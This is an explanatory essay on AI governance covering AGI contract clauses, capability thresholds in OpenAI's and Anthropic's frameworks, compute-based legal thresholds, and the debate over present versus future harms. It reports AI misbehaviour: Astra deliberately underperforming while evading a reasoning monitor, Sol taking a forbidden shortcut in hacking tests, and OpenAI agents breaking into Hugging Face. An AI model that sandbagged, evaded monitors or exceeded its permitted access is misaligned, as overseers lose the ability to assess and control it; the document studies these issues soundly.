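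Whoever applies the test also needs access to unreleased systems. Experts who could examine only released products would have missed the internal OpenAI model behind the proposed Navier–Stokes solution.

Tests also become less useful once developers start training for them. The parties then need a better test, but neither should be able to choose it after seeing the result. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they would define an automated AI researcher when they reached their target date of March 2028. A company may leave its own goal undefined until then, but a partner whose payments depended on the goal could hardly accept that.

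Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with their problem by renegotiating twice in about six months. Two companies that both want an agreement can do this in private. A law also binds people who take no part in negotiating it, so changes to its test should go through a public process in which they can object.

### The comparison with "reasonable care"

Someone might reply that law works well with vague words. People must take "reasonable care" not to injure others, and no statute lists every precaution. Courts gradually establish, case by case, what the phrase requires of a surgeon or a lorry driver. On this view, a court could do the same for AGI.

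Courts can apply "reasonable care" because they know what it is for. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, B < P × L. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution whose cost (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) times the size of the loss (L). Suppose a hospital could pay $50,000 a year for a nurse to check an AI system's test results, and without the check there is a 2% chance each year of an injury that costs $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, twice the cost of the check, so the hospital should pay for it. People can dispute the cost, the probability or the size of the loss, but they know that these are the figures they need to estimate.

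A judge interpreting "AGI" has no such question to ask. Courts have also decided many thousands of disputes about carelessness, and a mistake in one usually affects only the people involved. An AGI clause may come before a judge once, with billions of dollars at stake and no earlier decision to follow.

Vague terms can still work for rare and expensive events. Merger agreements often let a buyer withdraw if the company it is buying suffers a "material adverse effect", and seldom define this with a number. But a judge can compare the company's profits before and after the bad news, and knows that the clause is meant to protect the buyer from paying for a business that has lost much of its value.

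A contract could give "AGI" a similar purpose. OpenAI and Microsoft could have written that Microsoft's rights would end when OpenAI's systems could do so much of the economy's work that no single investor should have privileged access to them. A judge could then ask how much work the systems could do and ignore unrelated abilities, such as recognizing when a film is funny. The contract would also need to give the judge access to unreleased models. It could reduce Microsoft's rights in several steps, so that a wrong decision would do less harm and each decision would give some guidance for the next.

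A criminal law needs a clearer standard than civil liability does. A hospital that misjudges what care requires usually has to pay compensation, but an engineer who misjudged the Sanders–Casar definition could go to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. The engineer would need a clear answer before training the system, for example from an agency required to rule on her plans.

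Courts may apply the "reasonable care" standard to AI companies without deciding what AGI is. Arnold & Porter point out that voluntary promises like those in the White House accord can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the agent's developer had no outside auditor when its largest competitors had promised to use one.

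## Whether specific capability thresholds can replace the milestone

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI made rights depend on AGI without giving outsiders any way to tell when it had arrived. A company or government can avoid that problem by naming the particular ability that worries it and stating in advance what must happen once a model has that ability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the general form: if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays releasing or building the model until they are.

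### If a model can do X

The Carnegie Endowment's main example is about chemical and biological weapons. The *tripwire*, X, is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Y is a pair of safeguards. The developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice. The developer must also protect the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who had them could remove the model's other safeguards. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even store the model.

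This commitment does not mention a date or AGI, so Anna, who thinks advanced AI could come by 2028, and Ben, who thinks that very unlikely, could both sign it. Anna would expect it to require serious precautions soon, while Ben would expect it to require little more than regular testing for several years. A model skilled only in virology could trigger the precautions even if a model that could write superb novels did not.

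Forecasts still matter because safeguards take time to build. Suppose better security takes eight months to install, and the dangerous ability doubles every four months. If the company starts installing it only when tests show the ability has reached the dangerous level, it has to stop for eight months or break its commitment. Starting at a quarter of that level gives the company two doublings, or eight months, to finish the work. The Carnegie Endowment recommends a buffer of this kind. Choosing its size requires a forecast, but only of one ability over the next year or so, which is easier to make and check than a forecast of AGI.

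### How OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies this approach to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, setting two levels for each. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

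The cybersecurity levels refer to *zero-day* flaws, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about.

| Level | What the model can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Tight security, protection against misuse before release, and protection against the model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use |
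| Critical | Find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well as before release; development halts until OpenAI has specified what they must be |

Each model goes through a set of automated tests before release. OpenAI decides beforehand what score on each test would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. Testers use a version that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools, to learn what an attacker could get it to do. A group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and can ask for deeper investigation. The group then makes a recommendation, the company's top leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

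OpenAI first treated a model as having High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level. Without waiting to be sure, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could act by itself.

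ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws).

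The most direct evidence came from asking Astra to break into real software. OpenAI's experts supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas about where to look. After 29 hours it had escaped from a browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they set Astra to work on that version, which it broke into 12 hours later. Astra also turned an ordinary user's access to an operating system into full control in less than 12 hours.

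OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first Critical model. OpenAI released Astra two days later with safeguards it judged sufficient. By then, the company had trained Astra to refuse 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI had also reserved the most advanced abilities for a small group of testers and added monitoring that could stop the model mid-task.

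The threshold therefore changed what OpenAI did without anyone having to decide whether Astra was AGI. But it did not cause all of the delay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training its latest models, which OpenAI began after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not designated any earlier model as Critical.

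It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. In 2025 it said that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026 it still described the update as a future step, while smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI could say that these controls were the safeguards it had to specify, but a critic could answer that it specified them when the model already existed and customers were waiting for it.

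### Where other developers draw the line

In 2024, Anthropic's third "AI safety level" covered models that substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, and the company's first tests were about biological weapons. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a model at this level needed enough security to make theft unlikely by non-state actors and expensive for states. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release or store a model only if the model was well below the capability thresholds or already had the required safeguards.

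Anthropic has since distinguished between helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons and helping skilled teams make new, more destructive ones. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. It classes a model as High if it gives novices meaningful help with known threats, and as Critical if it enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole process itself with the right equipment.

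Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed "Critical Capability Levels", including one for such weapons, but did not say which safeguards each level required. The company would choose safeguards case by case, though it planned to be more specific later. An outsider could therefore check whether a model had reached a level, but not whether the company had responded as promised.

The companies differ more over AI research.

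| Company | Level | Test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | As useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Better than human research scientists, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | AI research threshold | A sustained doubling of the pace of progress |

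Readers found the wording about doubling in Anthropic's February 2026 policy unclear, so Anthropic (2026) revised the definition in April. METR's investigation of the company shows why the wording matters. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, or about 1.7 times if only AI's contribution counts. Whether a company at 1.9 has reached a threshold of 2 depends on what else it counts, how it measures progress and how long the faster pace has to last. Someone applying OpenAI's fivefold test could ignore these problems, since both figures are far below five.

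### Computing power and revenue as legal proxies

Legislators usually want a rule that applies before anyone has tested a model, so the EU's AI Act bases its rule on the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations, such as one multiplication). The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is less capable than presumed, and the Commission may designate models below the threshold for the same duties.

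California's SB 53 sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses similar criteria.

A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A *parameter* is one of the model's adjustable numbers, and a *token* is a word or part of a word. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much work, which makes six operations in total. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

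6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. The table compares this model with two variations. The last one uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, a common way to save computing power.

| Parameters working on each token | Training tokens | Operations | Over the EU's line? | Over California's? |
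|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No |

The formula covers only the main stage of training, so developers have to add the compute they use in later stages. It also doesn't measure what the model can do. The model in the last row could be nearly as dangerous as the one in the first, but it would fall below both thresholds.

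*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* discusses this problem as *governance misspecification*, in which a legal term no longer fits the purpose behind it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", starting at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective.

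The amount of computation used to train a model can also be a poor guide to its ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5, probably by starting from a smaller model and putting more effort into the later stages of training. A legal threshold set between the two amounts would have covered only the weaker model. Ability can change even without further training, as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize connected it to different software.

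Revenue is an even worse guide to danger. It mainly shows which companies can afford lawyers and testers. A well-funded start-up with no customers could build a dangerous model and escape duties that apply only to developers with high revenue.

Computing power is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. It is a reasonable way to decide who has to run tests, as long as the results then determine which safeguards the model needs. Testing a harmless model that exceeds the threshold is a smaller problem than missing a dangerous one below it, which is why the Commission's power to designate dangerous models below the threshold matters.

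### Whether the vagueness comes back

Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as High capability in biology if it gives "meaningful" help to novices. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or enabling all of them to. If 10,000 people with basic training tried, one would succeed under the first reading and all 10,000 under the second.

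The Critical level in cybersecurity has similar gaps. OpenAI's expert tests covered a browser and an operating system, which may or may not count as "many" systems. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have relied on that last finding. OpenAI has also defined High, the level below Critical, in more than one way. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, High includes models that can develop working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, which sounds a lot like Critical.

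The phrase "cannot rule out" comes from the way people test for danger. In the ideal experiment, testers would ask novices to make a weapon, give only some of them the AI, and compare how many in each group succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use easier tasks, such as answering questions about laboratory work. A model that fails an easier task is unlikely to manage the dangerous one, but a model that passes may not manage it either. As models improve, they pass more of the easier tests, so testers can no longer rule out danger even though they have not found it.

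Astra's results in biology show how much then depends on judgement. On one multiple-choice test about laboratory problems, the warning line was 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 90%, above the line. This is sensible, since an attacker might get around the refusals, but a different scoring rule would have given the opposite result. For some of the newer tests of Critical ability, OpenAI calls setting a line "difficult" and says it drew partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

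A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only Astra's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it hid anything in the real assessments. But OpenAI concluded that if Astra did try, the company would probably be unable to catch it reliably.

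Thresholds do not remove vagueness, but they make disputes easier to settle. If people disagree about whether Astra can break into a browser, they can test it on one. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a finding. Anyone still unconvinced by Irregular's result would be disagreeing about how many targets to attack and how well to defend them, and more tests would help. By contrast, Chen and colleagues, Chollet and Maudlin disagree about what a test of general intelligence should measure, so no test would satisfy all of them that Astra has it or lacks it.

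People can also agree to take precautions while the tests are unclear. Suppose extra safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent a $5 billion loss if the model turned out to be dangerous. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, they are worth paying for if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. Deciding whether the chance is that high is much easier for the company than deciding whether the model has crossed the threshold. Stating such a figure would also give "cannot rule out" a usable meaning, since nobody can rule out anything completely. OpenAI's framework relies on "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

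Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. It also expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. And if a company treats every new model as High, that level no longer separates risky models from safe ones. It becomes a minimum standard for everything the company builds, which may be reasonable but is a different policy from setting a capability threshold.

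### Rules that companies write for themselves

When OpenAI and Microsoft still had an AGI clause, each had a financial reason to dispute the other's reading of it. A safety framework involves no second company with a similar reason to dispute how it is read. OpenAI chose Astra's tests, set the scores that would count as warnings, and decided that the safeguards were good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally does not say how sure the company must be that safeguards work.

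OpenAI may also weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own protection stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit OpenAI, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the increase in risk was meaningful.

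Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped an earlier promise to pause development or release if the company could not provide the safeguards its policy required. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In place of the old commitments, it publishes a roadmap for its safety work and reports on the risks of its models, with some outside review.

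*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, defends the change by pointing out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a contract, but it also means that the promise people relied on was conditional. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by a research organisation, favours honesty about constraints over promises that a company won't keep. But it notes that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and it raises the concern that competitors will use the change as an excuse.

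Thresholds can also shift in practice without anyone rewriting them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines the commitments people might have written in 2020. One of its conditions for pausing AI development is that a model appears to deceive people or to fake having the goals its developers want. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met all its conditions, yet developers carried on. The list was written in hindsight, and people may have learned since 2020 that some of these behaviours are less dangerous than they sound. If a developer has published a commitment in advance, it at least has to explain why it changed its mind.

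A law can require that explanation. SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use, and they can face civil penalties if they do not follow it. They may change the framework but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This stops a company from quietly ignoring its own thresholds, but the company can still set more convenient ones. Preventing that would take a regulator with the power to set thresholds and see unreleased models.

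### Harms that no threshold catches

OpenAI's first framework had a threshold for persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in the 2025 version. A danger now qualifies only if it is severe, measurable and new, and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI argues that persuasion does not meet these criteria and that many of the solutions lie with society. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond but does not think this excuses the company. If chatbots gradually moved millions of people towards a false belief, there might be no particular day when a model became dangerous and no single conversation that did serious harm.

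Models can also be dangerous in combination, even when none of them is near a threshold. An attacker might use one company's model to find security flaws and another's to write convincing emails. Testing each model separately would miss this, although monitoring what users do might catch it.

Capability thresholds also don't show what a model is inclined to do. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks with a forbidden shortcut available. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcut in 56% of the tests. Astra, the more capable model, never did. If OpenAI had looked only at ability, it would have worried more about Astra than about Sol. Astra's result is encouraging, though OpenAI later warned that finding no failures in such tests does not prove that a model is reliable elsewhere.

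OpenAI now relies on more than its two levels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI also trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Such a safety review can stop a model for behaving badly even if the model has not crossed a new capability threshold.

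## Whether work on present harms competes with work on future systems

Capability thresholds lead companies to spend money and experts' time preparing for disasters that have mostly not happened. A simple program far below any threshold can still wrongly stop a family's benefits. Some critics say that attention to hypothetical future systems comes at the expense of people harmed in such ways. Others fear that if society acts only on proven harms, it will be unprepared for worse ones.

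### The case for putting present harms first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. DAIR (2023), the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, objected that the letter was about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms that companies were already causing. DAIR pointed to workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering models' outputs, artists whose work companies take for profit, and immigrants who face "digital border walls".

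The computer scientists Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe what they call the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. According to this argument, talent, funding and attention are limited, so focusing on unlikely catastrophes takes them away from harms that are already happening, often to marginalised people.

The argument that work on future systems competes with work on present harms is strongest where a resource is limited. A lawyer who spends this year drafting rules for superintelligence cannot spend it helping families appeal against benefit decisions. The families' losses are certain, while superintelligence may never exist. If the families have to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative risk, they might never get help.

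Some critics think the distraction is deliberate. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that by warning of future catastrophe, AI executives make present harms look small and portray themselves as the only people able to control the technology. He points out that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules for AI companies. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

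This order of events doesn't show that the warning caused the weakening. A politician who wanted to protect European companies from regulation might have done the same without hearing about extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises a similar doubt about the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI, since ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. But the paper accepts that executives who resist laws and propose to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms.

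Kayser-Bril works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. Its position is milder than his article. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the group says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects when AGI gets outsized attention, because existing models already need governing.

### The case for preparing early

The AI researcher Andrew Ng once said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that nobody could work on the problem productively when nobody had set foot on the planet.

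One argument for working on future systems now is that some preparations take longer than the warning is likely to last. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that staff from several rival AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for "pacing" AI development. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. But if governments ever want to slow development together, each will need a way to check that the others are doing so, and that will take time to develop.

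Political opportunities can also disappear. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that AI policy was still flexible because it was new, but would become more rigid as companies, officials and the public settled into fixed positions. Someone who waited for proof might therefore get it too late to act.

Waiting for certainty can also hurt people whom AI is already harming. Kayser-Bril describes how American cigarette companies decided in 1953 to answer evidence about smoking by calling for more research. People worried about present or future harms therefore have reason to resist demands for conclusive proof, though they may disagree about how much evidence is enough.

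### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

Researchers had noticed the split well before ChatGPT. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that each side had practical reasons to pay attention to the other. Today's policies and collaborations could affect how people handle advanced AI, and people working on immediate problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those focused on the long term.

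Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and questioned the distinction itself. They found that people used "near-term" and "long-term" to mix up four matters:

- **Capabilities:** whether the AI systems are current or much more advanced.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem well or are speculating.
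- **Extremity:** whether to consider effects of every size or give priority to very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree, and a problem can be "near-term" in one respect and "long-term" in another, as these three examples show.

| | A program wrongly stops benefits | A government uses face recognition to crush opposition | Advanced AI takes control from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Current | Much more advanced |
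| Impacts | Immediate | Could last for generations | Could be permanent |
| Certainty | High | Moderate | Disputed |
| Extremity | Serious for the families affected | Severe for a whole country | Extreme |

People who recognise only two camps can easily neglect the middle column. Prunkl and Whittlestone, for example, ask whether injustices caused by today's algorithms could make society permanently more unequal. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) examines how existing kinds of AI could worsen known threats to humanity's survival, even if nobody builds AGI.

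The terms "near-term" and "long-term" have also become less accurate since 2020. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If it is right, a problem called long-term could arrive before a court finishes hearing a lawsuit about a current benefits program.

Concern about advanced AI does not depend on expecting it soon. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and concluded that it was no threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticising, had never claimed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and useful it was to work on the problem already.

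Some of the disagreement is moral. A person who thinks we owe most to the worst-off people alive today has a reason to work on benefit decisions even if she accepts every AI Futures Project forecast. Separating the four matters would stop others from assuming that she doubts the forecasts, though it would not change her mind.

### Two fields that rarely engage with each other

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety by how they dealt with the other field. Most of them (95.4%) showed little or no serious engagement with it. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 included concerns from both fields without discussing how the fields disagree, 59 tried to connect the fields' problems, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

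A language model assigned the categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. The smaller counts are therefore uncertain, but such errors are unlikely to account for a figure as high as 95%.

Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than four-fifths of collaborations were between people in the same field. However, they assigned people to fields by searching for keywords, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. The separation may therefore be less sharp than the first figure suggests.

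Neither study shows that one field takes resources from the other. Researchers who never cite each other might compete for the same grants or depend on different funders. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, though they think it may be a main cause of the hostility.

### Backing the same policy for different reasons

Stix and Maas suggest that the two communities could cooperate through an *incompletely theorised agreement*, a term from constitutional law for when people support the same decision without agreeing on why it is right. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies helped to create. They recommend such agreements when action is urgent and people are unlikely to settle their deeper disagreement soon.

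They warn that a divided field can lose influence because politicians start to treat it as a set of rival interest groups. In the early 2000s, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public and missed a chance to get politicians involved in developing the technology responsibly. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting them. These cases make it plausible that unity works, though a few historical examples cannot prove it.

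Farah, who works on present harms, and Hugo, who works on advanced AI, would both support a law that requires companies and public bodies to report AI incidents to a regulator. Farah would support it because families who lose their benefits could find out that a program made the mistake and who was responsible. Hugo would support it because reports of near misses could reveal a growing danger before anyone gets hurt. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found a similar difference between the fields. Ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way to hold people accountable, while safety papers mostly treat it as a way to keep systems reliable.

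| | Farah | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| What should people report? | Harm to anyone, even from a very simple program | Dangerous behaviour by advanced models, even if it harms nobody |
| Who should see the reports? | The public, especially the people affected | Only regulators and researchers, if the details could help an attacker |
| What should the regulator investigate first? | Common and unfair harms | Incidents that could have ended in catastrophe |

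They can compromise on the first two questions. The law can cover both kinds of incident, and the regulator can publish every report while withholding details that would help attackers.

They stop agreeing when the regulator has to decide what to investigate. Suppose it receives 900 reports of wrong benefit decisions, which take two working days each, and 20 reports of AI agents escaping from test environments, which take 60 each. Investigating everything would take 3,000 working days, but the regulator has only 1,500.

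| Policy | Benefit decisions investigated | Escapes investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit decisions first | 750 | 0 |
| Escapes first | 150 | 20 |
| Equal time for each | 375 | 12 |

Here the two groups do compete, although both wanted the law. They could jointly ask for twice as many investigators, which would remove the conflict. If they expect that request to fail, they should agree on how to divide the investigators' time before the law passes, while each group still needs the other's support.

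Stix and Maas recognise that such agreements can break down unexpectedly, because people who have not discussed their reasons may not know where they will disagree. They also warn against agreeing only on a vague principle. If Farah and Hugo had endorsed "responsible reporting of incidents", they could have discovered later that they disagreed about what counts as an incident. An early compromise may also end a discussion that would have led both to a better policy.

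Few researchers have explored this common ground. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at papers that tried to connect AI safety and AI ethics. They found that 13 of the 38 papers from the safety side discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reporting, but only 1 of the 21 from the ethics side did.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

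They divided participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines about AI threatening humanity's survival, each with a short opening text. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

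People who read about extinction became more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. Their ratings rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they did not consistently become less worried about immediate harms, which participants in general considered more likely than catastrophe.

One result did point towards distraction. In the May experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the larger June experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect on the public's worries, but they don't rule out a small one.

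The experiments also can't show what happens to budgets or laws. Participants could rate two dangers equally high, whereas money spent on one can't be spent on the other. The control group read nothing, but in practice a front-page article about extinction may replace one about benefit decisions. The participants were also members of the public who had just read a few headlines, rather than legislators who had heard the same warnings for years. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* reduce awareness of present problems.

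Other tests suggest that warning about extinction is a poor way to get the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomised trial from March 2026 in which the Social Change Lab asked 3,467 British adults how willing they were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of any harm. Someone worried about extinction may therefore win more public support for regulation by talking about jobs. However, these results provide little evidence about wealthy donors or heads of government, who may respond to different arguments.

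### Where money and official attention go

Concern about human extinction has attracted both money and political attention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. It also mentions that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, convened an international summit on such risks in 2023.

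Showing that such money came at the expense of people harmed now requires knowing what the donors would otherwise have funded. Suppose a foundation spends $8 million on present harms and $2 million on future systems. The next year it spends $9 million on present harms and $11 million on future systems. The amount for present harms has risen, but its share has fallen from 80% to 45%. People harmed now lost up to $9 million if the foundation would otherwise have spent the extra money for future systems on them, but nothing if that money came from a donor interested only in extinction risk.

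Public records rarely show whether work on present harms competes with work on future systems, and even the total spent on AI safety is uncertain. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated in November 2026, describes many of its figures as best guesses. For Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders, the bulletin relied on published grants because its compilers did not know how much the organisation gave to AI safety in unpublished grants.

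A single grant for AI safety can look like competition with work on present harms, but it doesn't show that anybody working on rights received less. In 2026 the Packard Foundation gave $150,000 to a series of international meetings on AI safety. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists the grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance", a heading that could also have covered help for people whom AI systems treat unfairly.

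Experts' time may be scarcer than money. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, made five grants in the first half of 2026, some of them to help regulators test advanced AI models for the right risks. It says these regulators are small teams that depend on outside experts. Even a donation that takes no money from other work can draw an experienced tester away from checking hospital software.

Laws also influence which problems people work on. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that companies prioritize discrimination, hate speech and harmful content partly because regulations cover them. It argues that deskilling and addiction get too little attention, even though both are present harms. It does not measure how much difference regulation makes, but if it is right, people harmed now may gain more from a law that covers their problem than from cuts to research on superintelligence.

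### Moral status

A being has *moral status* if people ought to respect its interests for its own sake, as most people think they should avoid hurting a mouse. The ethical question of whether an AI system could have moral status does not depend on when AGI arrives or how AGI is defined. Philosophers usually base moral status on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, though some think that agency, the capacity to have and pursue goals of one's own, could be enough.

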